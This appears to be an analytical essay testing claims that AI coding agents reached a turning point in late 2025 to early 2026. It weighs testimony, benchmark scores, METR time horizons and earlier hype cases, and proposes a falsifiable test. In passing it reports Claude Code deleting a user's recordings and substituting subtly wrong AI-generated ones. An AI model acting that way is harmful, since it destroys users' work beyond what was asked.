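# Claims that AI autonomy has reached a turning point, and how to test them

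## What was claimed in the winter of 2025–26

A turning-point claim is a statement that the ability or autonomy of AI systems changed in kind, not only in degree, at a particular date. Such claims appear every few months. One that spread unusually widely was about computer programming. In early 2026, several well-known software developers wrote that AI coding systems had gone from unreliable to dependable in November or December 2025. Other people then took the claim as a warning about office work in general, so whether it is true matters to many people who don't program.

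The systems in question are coding agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, uses tools and acts on the results towards a goal somebody gave it. Given a bug report, a chatbot returns text, while a coding agent opens the files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. A model alone can only produce text, so it needs a harness, the software around it that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses (OpenAI also uses the name Codex for some of its models). A model may do well in one harness and badly in another, so when people write that "the agents got better", the model, the harness or both may have improved.

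### The claims

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer whose weblog follows language models closely, wrote on 4 January 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, "in November", felt to him like an inflection point. He explained that models get slightly better in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", and suddenly many harder coding problems open up. On this account, the models need not have changed in any unusual way. If repairing an agent's mistakes takes a little longer than doing the job by hand, people have little reason to use it, but one more small improvement can make it worth using.

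Earlier that day Willison had quoted Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google. She said she had given Claude Code a three-paragraph description of a system for coordinating many agents, and in an hour it generated "what we built last year". She also wrote that the result was imperfect and that she was building a toy version to evaluate the tool. Her description may reflect a good deal of human thought, because her colleagues had been working on the problem since the previous year.

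Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, wrote in late February that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted by Willison, 26 February 2026). He credited the models' higher quality, their coherence over long tasks and their tenacity. He went further than Willison's sentence by denying outright that this was progress as usual. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* gives his example of a video-analysis dashboard, which he described in plain English. An agent worked for 30 minutes, solved the problems it ran into and delivered the finished dashboard. He said this would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

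The longest account came the next day from Max Woolf (2026), in *An AI agent coding skeptic tries AI agent coding, in excessive detail*. Woolf is a data scientist who had published his doubts about agents in May 2025, and who in the autumn got little help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model Anthropic had released in September. Around Thanksgiving he tried Opus 4.5. He first asked it for a script that collects data on a YouTube channel's videos, a job he could judge because he had once done it himself. The script worked the first time, for up to 20,000 videos, and he found it more robust than his own version from 2021, though it leaked his secret access key into its log. He then tried harder projects, including a word-cloud program in Rust, a programming language he does not know well. He had asked new models for this program for years and got half-finished code back, but Opus 4.5 wrote one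 with all the features he wanted. By February he had agents rewriting standard machine-learning algorithms, and he measured one of the results at 9 to 30 times the speed of the usual Python package. He concluded that Opus 4.5 and its successors are "an order of magnitude better" than models from just months before.

Woolf does not say what scale his claim of a tenfold improvement refers to, and his own account gives reasons to credit more than the model. When he moved to Opus 4.5, he also set up his first AGENTS.md file, a page of standing rules that the agent reads before it starts. He suspects that this file may be the main difference between people who get good results and people who get bad ones. His prompts also grew into long lists of requirements, and the machine-learning work, the most impressive part, relied on newer models from February 2026. So the model, the instructions and the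 user's skill all changed together. The word-cloud program comes nearest to a fair before-and-after test, but the later request was far more detailed than the old one.

On 1 May, Martin Fowler (2026) added an entry on the episode, *November Inflection*, to his online reference on software development, which gave it something like official standing. Fowler, whose books on software design many programmers own, credits Opus 4.5 in particular, coupled with the Claude Code harness. His short entry is better read as an endorsement than as a new observation, because it rests on two quotations. One is Willison's sentence, and the other is from Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades of programming.

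Most people met the idea in another form, through Matt Shumer's essay *Something big is happening in AI* (2026). Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, compared the moment to February 2020, when only a few people were talking about a new virus. The essay was first published on 9 February and drew tens of millions of impressions within a day, according to vibecodehq's *Matt Shumer's 'Something Big Is Happening' Went Viral*.

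### Karpathy's reversal

Karpathy's words carried weight partly because he had recently been a doubter. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that agents "just don't work" and that fixing them would take about a decade. Fortune (2025) repeated the remark for readers who feared for their jobs. When he changed his mind in January, the headline of The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* mentioned that he had called agents "useless".

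The interview is milder than that. Karpathy was talking about an agent that one could hire in place of an employee or an intern, which would remember what people tell it and be able to operate a computer. A minute earlier he had called the existing agents "extremely impressive" and said that he used Claude and Codex every day. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, pointed out at once that human replacements were not going to arrive in 2025, but that coding agents that run tools in a loop "are here already". The October and February remarks are therefore partly about different things, and a person could have held both opinions at the same time.

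Part of the reversal is real, though. Karpathy had just spent a little over a month writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that show every step of building a small ChatGPT-like system. He found agents good at routine code that is common on the internet. They also helped him rewrite one component in Rust, where he had a Python version he understood and tests to check against. But they hindered him on the core of the project. Nanochat trains on eight processors that have to share their results, and he had written his own routine for this, but the models kept trying to bring back the standard one. He used coding agents daily, and he judged them "not net useful".

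In his January post, as The Decoder reports it, Karpathy estimated that he went from about 80 percent manual coding and 20 percent agents in November to the reverse in December. He wrote that the agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". These are his own estimates, and the work may have changed along with the tools. He had described nanochat as a poor fit for agents, while a dashboard is much more ordinary software. In March 2026, Willison (2026) described a new system of Karpathy's in which a coding agent runs hundreds of semi-autonomous experiments to find better ways of training nanochat. This allows a closer comparison, because agents had been no use to him on the same project five months before. It counts in favour of a real change, though tuning a finished program against a score is easier to hand over than writing the program.

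Karpathy qualified his claims throughout. He opened the February sentence about agents that "basically work" by warning of "a number of asterisks", and wrote in the same post that agents still need a person's direction, judgement, taste and oversight. In his January post, he advised anyone whose code matters to watch the models "like a hawk", because they make a wrong assumption and build on it without checking, do not ask when they are confused, and will write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. For him, the main gain was being able to take on more projects, including some beyond his own knowledge, and speed was secondary. He was describing a very useful tool that needs a supervisor and is still some distance from working on its own.

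### Which month, and which models

Willison's January note mistakenly credits GPT-5.2 with a change in November. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, dates the model to 11 December 2025 in its table of models. On the page where he collects his posts on the subject, Willison names Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 instead. In a talk of 19 May 2026, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) listed GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 Codex Max and Opus 4.5, which had overtaken one another as the supposed best model within a single month. Fowler's entry still places GPT-5.2 in November, which suggests that he took the date from Willison along with the quotation.

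By May the claim had also softened. Willison now said that agents had gone from "often-work to mostly-work". This differs so much from Karpathy's "didn't work" that evidence supporting one claim may well refute the other.

Other accounts give a wider range of dates. The writer Paul Ford, whom Willison quotes from the *New York Times*, said that Claude Code "suddenly got much better" in November. In *My personal tipping point*, a developer who writes as levon003 (2026) dated the change in his work to the week of 12 to 16 January, with Opus 4.5. *An AI Odyssey, Part 4* describes two jumps, one in the summer of 2025 and one in December and January. Its author roughly estimates that agents helped with 20 percent of his coding effort in August and about 60 percent by the time of writing. Shumer's essay, as summarized in Bloola's *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), points to the models released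 on 5 February. An early version of The Decoder's February report and gentic.news' *AI Agents Cross the Reliability Threshold* both gave the date as "December 2026", which had not yet arrived.

Some of this scatter reflects when people had time to test the models. Fowler points out that the Christmas break gave busy people a couple of weeks to try the new ones. A programmer who last tested an agent in August and tried again on 27 December would see four months of progress at once, and would naturally remember it as a jump in December. Willison says that the change took a while to become clear, and the title of his post on the day Opus 4.5 came out was about how hard new models had become to evaluate. His holiday enthusiasm also cooled. He has quietly retired quite a few of the projects he started over the break, and describes one of them as buggy, slow and insecure. The date when people noticed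 a change is therefore weak evidence for when it happened, though none of this shows that the models stood still.

Not everyone noticed a change. In January a developer called terabytest asked on the programmers' forum Hacker News (*Ask HN*) for real evidence that coding with agents works, because he could not reproduce what others reported. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* (2026) describes an agent that kept adding makeshift rules when a principled solution existed, even after recognising that the rules were not enough. Addy Osmani (addyo) suggests in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* that Karpathy's flip may hold more for new or personal projects than for old code that a company already depends on, which could reconcile the two camps. Woolf's and Willison's projects and Karpathy's dashboard are nearly all new or personal.

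### What there is to measure

Because testimony cannot settle the date of a turning point, people turn to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that anyone can use to compare models. SWE-bench Verified, for example, takes real problem reports from open-source software and checks whether a model's repair passes the project's tests. A reader of the figures that Willison collected in November 2025 could find either a plateau or a leap in the same week's announcements, depending on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported 77.9 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, against 77.2 percent for September's Sonnet 4.5, which is almost no progress. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the tasks involve working through a computer's command line, the same two models scored 58.1 and 42.8 percent.

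Two measures are meant to get round this. The time horizon, developed by the research organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, runs the models on the same tasks and works out the length at which success falls to the chosen rate. A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours would fail about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The time horizon does not measure how long the model itself keeps running, so it cannot be inferred from Ford's remark that Claude Code can now "run for a full hour". The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is Epoch AI's single score for each model, estimated from results on many benchmarks. The calculation estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together,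 so that models with results on different benchmarks can be placed on one scale.

Both of these measure ability. Autonomy is the share of choosing, planning, doing, checking and correcting that a system does without a person. It comes in degrees, and Karpathy spoke in October of an "autonomy slider". For example, Woolf chose to build a program that turns icons into images and wrote the requirements, and Opus 4.5 wrote the code and a set of tests. Woolf then saw that curves came out jagged at large sizes, guessed which component was to blame and named a possible replacement. The agent confirmed the fault with a web search and replaced the component. So the agent did nearly all of the doing and much of the correcting, but Woolf did the choosing and made the check that found the fault. Similarly, Osmani quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as saying that agents write "pretty much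 100%" of his team's code, but that figure covers only the doing, not the choosing, planning, checking or correcting.

The claims leave these questions, roughly in the order in which a careful reader would take them:

1. How did earlier announcements of this kind turn out, and did this one spread because of its evidence or because it made a good story?
2. What exactly changed, in which models and for which work, in words precise enough that evidence could count against them?
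3. Do time horizons and the ECI show a break in late 2025, or did steady progress carry agents past the point where they became worth using?
4. In the cases that people cite, how much of the choosing, planning, doing, checking and correcting did the agent do?
5. Did the change reach finished software, working life and company revenue?
6. Are AI systems now speeding up the making of their own successors?
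7. How much confidence do the forecasts that writers build on the claim deserve?

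## How turning-point stories are built, and how earlier ones turned out

Willison and Karpathy wrote about coding tools, mainly for programmers. In February 2026, Matt Shumer took a similar message to a general audience and expanded it into a warning that nothing people do on a computer is safe in the medium term. His essay may have spread so widely because its evidence was good, or because it made a good story. Examining its claims and structure partly answers which.

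### The parts of Shumer's essay

Shumer opens in February 2020, when people who stockpiled toilet paper still looked like cranks. He writes that AI is now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid. The comparison raises the stakes and answers doubters in advance, because he predicts that readers will find the claim overblown. But it relies on a single alarm that proved right, whereas many people feared the worst from the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which turned out much milder. In *Love It If We Made It*, M.G. Siegler objects to the implied speed. Covid changed daily life within weeks, but he expects the effects of AI to take far longer and suggests climate change as a closer comparison.

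The next part of a turning-point story is a date. Shumer says "something clicked" on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. This is later than the dates Willison and Karpathy gave, but precise enough to check. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) lists the new model's scores beside those of its predecessors. On OSWorld-Verified, where a model operates a desktop computer by looking at the screen, the score rose from 38.2 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex to 64.7 percent, compared with about 72 percent for people. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it rose from 64.0 to 77.3 percent. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs in four programming languages, it barely changed, from 56.4 to 56.8 percent. GDPval, which covers well-specified office tasks from 44 occupations, is the closest of these tests to the legal and financial work that Shumer warns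 about. On that test, the new model scored 70.9 percent, the same as GPT-5.2.

The two models also differ in METR's time horizons. According to Akimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, METR put the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, more than twice the previous record, and that of GPT-5.3-Codex at 6.5 hours, about 1 percent below GPT-5.2. METR lowered its values for recent models in March, but not by enough to close such a gap. In the retelling of the essay in Fanpage.it's *Cosa dice il saggio virale sull'IA*, GPT-5.3-Codex was the model that finally convinced Shumer, although it showed no progress over GPT-5.2 on the measure he relies on.

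Most of the essay is testimony. Shumer says he describes the app he wants, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to find it finished. By then the agent has written the code, opened the app, clicked through the buttons and revised the app. When he tests the result, "it's usually perfect". He names no app, shows no code and gives no count of failures. Other people who use such tools report more problems. A teacher of business executives, writing in *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, finds Claude Code hugely valuable, but says it made basic mistakes three times that day. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who was building an app with correctly pronounced English sounds when Claude Code deleted her recordings and replaced them with AI-generated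 ones that were all subtly wrong. Clicking through the buttons or checking only that the app runs would not reveal this error.

Shumer's testimony is decent evidence that an agent can sometimes build a whole app unattended, but poor evidence of how often this happens, and worse evidence about other professions. He says that he and his colleagues are "not making predictions", only describing what has already happened in their own jobs, but a few paragraphs later he predicts the same for law, medicine and accounting within one to five years. That is a large step, as the business teacher's reply explains. An agent can check much of its own work on a program, because the program either runs or fails, but no automatic test can tell whether a lawyer reviewed a contract correctly, because that depends on the client's strategy.

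The only measurements in the essay are METR's. According to the business teacher's summary, Shumer extends METR's trend to days of independent work within a year, weeks within two and months within three. The arithmetic roughly holds. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. If the horizon doubles every seven months, about the pace METR found over the long run, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or 3.3, in a year. It would then reach 16 hours (two working days) after one year, 52 hours (a little over a working week) after two and 170 hours (about a working month) after three.

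A reader would naturally take "a month of independent work" to mean reliable work. Marcus objects that Shumer leaves out the success rate, which is 50 percent. At 80 percent, the horizon of Opus 4.5 drops to 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Marcus also objects that the tasks are only about coding. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* largely supports him, as the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but at different levels, which supports Shumer on the direction but not on his dates. In January, weeks before the essay, METR (2026) had warned that speculation about months-long horizons is "fraught". All its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take a person months require working with other people.

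A steady doubling is also poor evidence for a turning point, because no date on such a curve is special. Shumer partly admits this when he writes that the change clicked for him less like a light switch than like noticing that rising water has reached your chest. Willison's invisible line is a similar image.

The longer version of Shumer's essay, as Bloola reproduces it, also claims that AI is now building the next AI. Shumer quotes OpenAI's sentence that GPT-5.3-Codex "was instrumental in creating itself" and tells his readers to read it again. He then describes an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a smarter one faster, a process usually called recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's own examples are more ordinary. Its staff used early versions of the model to monitor and debug the training run, find faults in the harness and analyse the logs of test users. In the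 last case, a researcher asked how much more work the model did per turn, and the model wrote simple text classifiers to estimate it. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called "Codex built itself" an overstatement, because other software companies already used AI for similar jobs. OpenAI does claim a "powerful acceleration" of its research, which needs a separate test.

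The essay ends by advising readers to pay $20 a month for the best model, practise for an hour a day, save money and avoid new debt. In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pedro Pavón argues that an hour a day is laughably little if the forecast is true. This seems a weak objection, since small precautions make sense when nobody knows how likely the danger is. Siegler had asked Claude to write a rebuttal of the essay in his style, and Claude's text makes the same objection and several of Pavón's other points, partly in the same words. Whatever the reason for this overlap, the two count as one critic.

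On 11 February, Fortune printed a shortened version of the essay that left out the parts that can be checked, namely the releases of 5 February, METR's measurements and the model that helped to create itself. It kept only the pandemic, the testimony and the advice.

### Its reach and its author

The essay's view count became part of the story. The business teacher gives 20 million views in the first 24 hours. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers*, gives 55 million in a day. QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), a repost of a New York magazine interview, gives 73 million by the morning of 12 February and warns that X's figures are not always reliable. A week later, Parmy Olson (2026), in *The AI panic ignores something important*, gave more than 80 million. Fanpage.it reported these views as 80 million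 people who had read the essay.

According to X's help page on view counts, a post gains a view when a logged-in user sees it anywhere on the service, such as in the home feed or in a search, and the same user can count more than once. A person who scrolls past the headline therefore counts as much as one who reads all 5,000 words. The view count shows that X displayed the post an enormous number of times, but how many people finished it or believed it is unknown.

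Shumer has an interest in what his readers conclude. His company sells the writing assistant HyperWrite, and he invests in other AI companies. In the essay he recommends that readers follow him on X to learn which model is best. X also pays users whose posts go viral, as Haley Nahman, in *The "world" according to AI pushers*, points out. She adds that a traditional publisher would have asked what the author stood to gain before giving him the space. (Fortune, a traditional publisher, did print it, and its own AI editor, Kahn, wrote the next day that it rested on flawed assumptions.)

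Shumer's record matters more than his interest, because readers of the essay have to trust results that only he has seen. On 5 September 2024 he released Reflection 70B, a language model that he presented as the best open-source model in the world. Outside researchers could not reproduce its scores. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B model maker breaks silence amid fraud accusations* reports that he was silent for nearly two days, then apologised and said that he had got ahead of himself. The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) adds, in an update of 5 October, that he had acknowledged the model did not reach the benchmark results he first reported. He also had an undisclosed interest in Glaive, the company whose platform he said had generated the training data, according to Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI*. Some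 users accused him of fraud, and others suspected that the model on offer was Anthropic's Claude under another name, but those are allegations. His own admissions are enough to make his unrecorded tests of 2026 weak evidence, though they have no bearing on METR's figures or on what OpenAI wrote.

Some readers dismissed the essay as "AI-generated word salad", according to Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* Shumer replied, Fanpage.it reports, that he had "obviously" used AI to organise his thoughts and improve the writing, but that the thoughts were all his own. He also thanked three people for reviewing drafts. By this account, AI had much less autonomy in writing the essay than he describes it having in his programming.

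### What critics conceded

The critics differ more from one another than from Shumer. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier (2026) accept that AI now completes long, complex tasks at record speed, but they object to Shumer's alarm. They argue that opening with a pandemic that killed millions makes people defensive and encourages legislators to restrict a technology that could be "the greatest democratizing event of all time". They also say he contradicts himself by complaining that a few hundred researchers are shaping the future while showing that anyone can now make an app from a few sentences. These claims are compatible, because a handful of companies can decide what the models are able to do while millions of customers decide how to use them. Chilson and Frazier are also advocates for AI. Both work with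 the Abundance Institute, where Chilson is head of AI policy, and they end with a list of measures to promote AI use. Their article is about how people should feel about AI's capabilities and does not help establish whether Shumer has described them correctly.

Abram Brown of The Information calls the Covid comparison misguided and points to the author's economic interest. He still agrees that there has been an inflection point, "judging just by capital expenditures". But spending reflects what investors expect, and they may be wrong.

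Marcus's concession is more telling, because he has criticised language models for years and calls the essay "weaponized hype". He writes that Shumer "is actually correct that something has changed recently", and that people can leave the newest systems to work with less supervision. A friend of his, a skilled programmer, had the same experience as Shumer, except that the tools only work "sometimes". The friend thinks this makes them more dangerous, since people stop checking a system that nearly always looks right. So a supporter and a hostile critic agree that something has changed but disagree about reliability, which can be measured.

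The business teacher checked the essay's main facts and found them largely solid. The essay's advice to try a current paid model before judging is also sound, since someone who last used a free chatbot in 2024 had no basis for saying what agents could do in 2026. Trey Causey, who recommends the essay to his newsletter readers, argues that people may game benchmarks, but that practically every benchmark, old or new, shows the same upward trend. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks progress has stopped, but it does little to support the claim that progress departed from the trend in February.

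Shumer's own defence was milder than the essay. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI*, he denied wanting to scare anyone and argued that people deserve a warning "even if there's a small chance" that things go as he expects. He added that the world may become very weird in the coming years, "or we may not!" A small chance of great upheaval is worth a warning, but the essay, which reached 80 million views, claimed that the future is already here and just hasn't reached the reader yet.

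### Why such stories spread

Sociologists have an explanation for turning-point stories that doesn't assume anyone is dishonest. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup, Brown, Konrad and colleagues, 2006) reviews research on the effects promises have before anyone knows whether they are true. A bold promise attracts money, talent and attention. Other people then make plans that depend on it, which puts pressure on those who made the promise to deliver. Harro van Lente, a co-author, had described this in the 1990s as a cycle in which promises turn into requirements. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. Chip makers and their suppliers planned for the next doubling because they expected their competitors to do the same, which helped keep the doubling going.

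The evidence for this theory consists mostly of case histories like that one. They show convincingly that companies act on shared expectations, but not how much of the result the expectation caused, because nobody can rerun the history of the chip industry without Moore's law. Investors may also back a promise because they have good reason to think it true. Still, the theory fits the events of 2026 quite well, because money that belief brought in is being used as evidence for the belief. Brown puts Silicon Valley's spending on AI at roughly $425 billion in 2025 and over $600 billion planned for 2026, and Shumer cites the trillions that rich institutions are committing as a reason to believe him.

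The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a related pattern when he studied missile guidance in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The people who built the systems knew their weaknesses and had doubts, while people who were committed to the technology but didn't build it were the most certain. MacKenzie called this the certainty trough. Shumer, who builds products on other companies' models and writes that he has almost no influence over them, would belong to the second group, and Karpathy, who qualified his claims, would be closer to the first. But Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicts that AI will eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Nobody is much closer to the technology than he is, so the trough explains only some of the confidence.

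Word choice also contributes to turning-point stories. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, complained in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976) that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names such as "understand" and then believed that the programs understood. He suggested calling the same code G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood. The word "agent" can lead to the same mistake. In the technical sense, an agent is a language model in a loop with tools, but in ordinary English it is a person who acts for somebody else and answers for the result. Someone can establish that a product is an agent in the technical sense and leave the audience believing that it is one in the ordinary sense. According to Pavón, who teaches AI law, Shumer does something similar when he credits the new model with judgement and taste, when he has observed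 only that it made design decisions he liked.

McDermott offered examples and no experiments, but there is some experimental support. Langer, Hunsicker, Feldkamp and colleagues (2022), in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, described automated decision systems to lay people under different names and found that the name affected what people thought of them. This is evidence about first impressions, so it doesn't show whether a misleading word still has an effect after months of daily use. McDermott's remedy is easy to apply, however. "Our agents can now do a developer's job" becomes "a language model in a loop now passes these tests this often", and a reader can see at once whether the speaker has named any tests.

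### Earlier claims and their outcomes

True stories spread too, so none of this shows whether a given claim is true. A reader can get a starting estimate of how likely it is to be true from a reference class, the set of similar earlier claims whose outcomes are known.

In July 1958, the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The evidence was a simulation on a large computer that, after about 50 trials, could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple machines of this type could not make certain basic distinctions, and interest fell away for years. Rosenblatt was working on the right kind of machine, since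 neural networks with many more layers now talk, see and write, but that took more than half a century.

Minsky appears next on most lists. In November 1970, Life magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. The article was about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could plan its way around a few rooms and push blocks. No such machine as the quotation described existed by 1978. But Minsky later denied having said it, so the case may be better evidence of how magazines report predictions than of what experts predict. Geoffrey Hinton is on record as saying in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. He was relying on rapid progress in image recognition. Ten years later, the number of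 radiologists has grown, as the business teacher notes.

Three more recent claims resemble the one about November 2025 much more closely, because they concern agents. Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023. It ran GPT-4 in a loop so that the model could break a goal into steps and carry them out. Within weeks, over 100,000 users had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Karpathy called such programs the next frontier of prompt engineering. The evidence was mostly demonstrations. Later that year, *GAIA* (Mialon et al., 2023) tested Auto-GPT on questions that are simple for people but require several steps, such as searching the web and reading a file. Auto-GPT answered about 14 percent of the easiest questions and almost none of the harder ones, while people got 92 percent of the whole set right.

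In March 2024, the company Cognition announced Devin as "the first AI software engineer". It released videos and reported that Devin had repaired 13.86 percent of a sample of SWE-bench problems without help, compared with about 2 percent for the best earlier system. Three members of the research lab Answer.AI later spent a month with Devin. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) reports that it completed three of the 20 tasks they gave it (15 percent), failed 14 and left three unclear. They could not tell in advance which tasks would succeed, and Devin once spent more than a day on something that the hosting service it was using did not support. The close match with Cognition's score is partly luck, because the tasks were different, but the score, unlike the slogan, gave readers about the right expectation.

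The next such claim was that 2025 would be "the year of agents". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that January that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" during the year and materially change what companies produce. He based this on OpenAI's expectations and cited no measurements. In October, the *Remote Labor Index*, published by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tested agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. The best agent completed 2.5 percent of them to a standard that a client would accept. Programmers had adopted coding agents in large numbers by then, though. Whether Altman was right depends on what "agent" means. If it means what it does when applied to a person, as "join the workforce" strongly suggests, he was wrong about 2025.

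The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 produced two opposite claims in the same week. Altman compared talking to it with talking to an expert with a PhD in any subject. Users found it disappointing, partly because a fault in the system that switched between models made it seem much less intelligent on the first day, and many demanded the return of the older GPT-4o. Commentators then announced a different turning point, the end of rapid progress. In the New Yorker, Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. But METR measured a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, against about an hour and a half for the best OpenAI model of the spring, which was in line with the earlier trend. The models that impressed Willison and Woolf arrived three months later. Some people had concluded from a bad launch that progress was stalling, which is the same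 kind of error as predicting runaway progress after a good week.

Sceptics have lost other arguments too. In 1997, soon after a computer beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. It took 19 years. In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his midterm exam, graded it a D, and bet that no AI would earn As on five out of six of his exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same exam that March. Marcus, whose criticism of Shumer is mostly sound, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. He says he meant a wall in reliability and reasoning, where problems remain. That defence is reasonable, but it resembles enthusiasts' claims that their early predictions were right in spirit.

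### Why the list gives no base rate

Counting these cases can't show how often turning-point claims fail, because nobody drew them at random. Writers remember the perceptron because the forecast was so wrong, while people soon stop thinking of a claim that came true as a claim. Suppose people made 100 such claims and 30 were true. If half of the false ones became famous, but only one in ten of the true ones, a later writer would find 35 famous failures and three famous successes. The writer would estimate from that list a success rate of 8 percent, when the real rate was 30 percent. The cases are not independent either, since Auto-GPT, Devin and the year of agents are more or less the same claim made three times. The verdict also depends on when it is made, since a reader in 1975 would have judged the perceptron a plain failure.

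A proper base rate would require a rule for finding claims that does not depend on how they turned out. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) came closer to this with 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. It found that experts and amateurs gave similar dates, and that a large share of predictions put the event 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Karpathy's statement that coding agents work now differs from these forecasts because it is about the present, so people can test it without waiting decades.

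The list does show which evidence was informative at the time. For Auto-GPT and Devin, success rates on fixed tasks were a much better guide to the product than the demonstrations, and both rates were low. The agents of November 2025 had high rates. Their models solved about 77 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, whereas Devin had solved about 14 percent of its SWE-bench sample. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Verified is a cleaned-up selection and the newer models may have seen some of the problems in training. Even so, the gap is large enough that Devin's failure is a poor reason to dismiss what Willison and Karpathy reported.

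Most technologies do not follow the hype cycle, a curve that the consulting firm Gartner has published since 1995. On this curve, every technology climbs to a peak of inflated expectations, falls into a trough of disillusionment and then rises slowly to productive use. Readers often use it because it suits both critics, who can place AI agents at the peak, and enthusiasts, who can describe any disappointment as the trough before the recovery. The investor Michael Mullany, in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), reviewed two decades of Gartner's charts and found that many technologies appeared for a single year and then vanished. The Economist, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through all three stages. Many became common without any slump, and about six in ten of those that fell into the trough never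 came out.

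## Stating the claim so that it could be wrong

Auto-GPT and Devin were fairly easy to judge, because other people ran them on fixed tasks and counted the successes. Nobody can yet test Karpathy's claim that "coding agents basically work" in the same way, because he can attribute a failure to one of his caveats, and a sceptic can dismiss a success by saying the task was easy. To make the claim testable, its author has to state which systems and tasks it covers, how often the systems succeed, how much a person helps, what they are compared with, and which result would count against it.

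Karpathy's dashboard example specifies the task and the amount of help, but one success doesn't establish a success rate. According to The Decoder, he compared an agent in February with himself in November. To support his claim, he would need to compare it with an agent in November, which might also have succeeded.

One testable version of the claim, with numbers chosen only for illustration, is that Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code with one page of instructions and no further help, completes at least 70 of 100 small new programs that would each take an experienced programmer a day or two. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months earlier, completes fewer than 30 with the same instructions and the same version of Claude Code. The programmers who wrote the instructions decide whether to accept the results, without knowing which model produced them. The claim is false if Opus completes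 fewer than 70 or Sonnet completes 30 or more. Scores of 60 for Sonnet and 80 for Opus would refute Karpathy's "didn't work" but support Willison's later version, that agents went from "often-work to mostly-work". Whoever runs the test has to set these thresholds before seeing the results, and the answer will hold only for small new programs.

### Four meanings of "turning point"

Even a claim with all these details can describe four different events. Suppose that agents complete 40 percent of some set of tasks in August 2025 and improve by 2 points a month. In a level jump, the success rate rises by an extra 10 points in December and then keeps climbing by 2 points a month. In a slope change, December may look ordinary, but the rate climbs by 4 points a month from then on. Agents can also cross a usefulness threshold without either change. The rate goes from 46 percent in November to 48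 in December, as the old trend predicts, but using the agent saves time only above 47 percent. Finally, agents may have passed the usefulness threshold in September, and programmers only found out in December, when they had time to try them.

Karpathy's sentence can carry any of these meanings:

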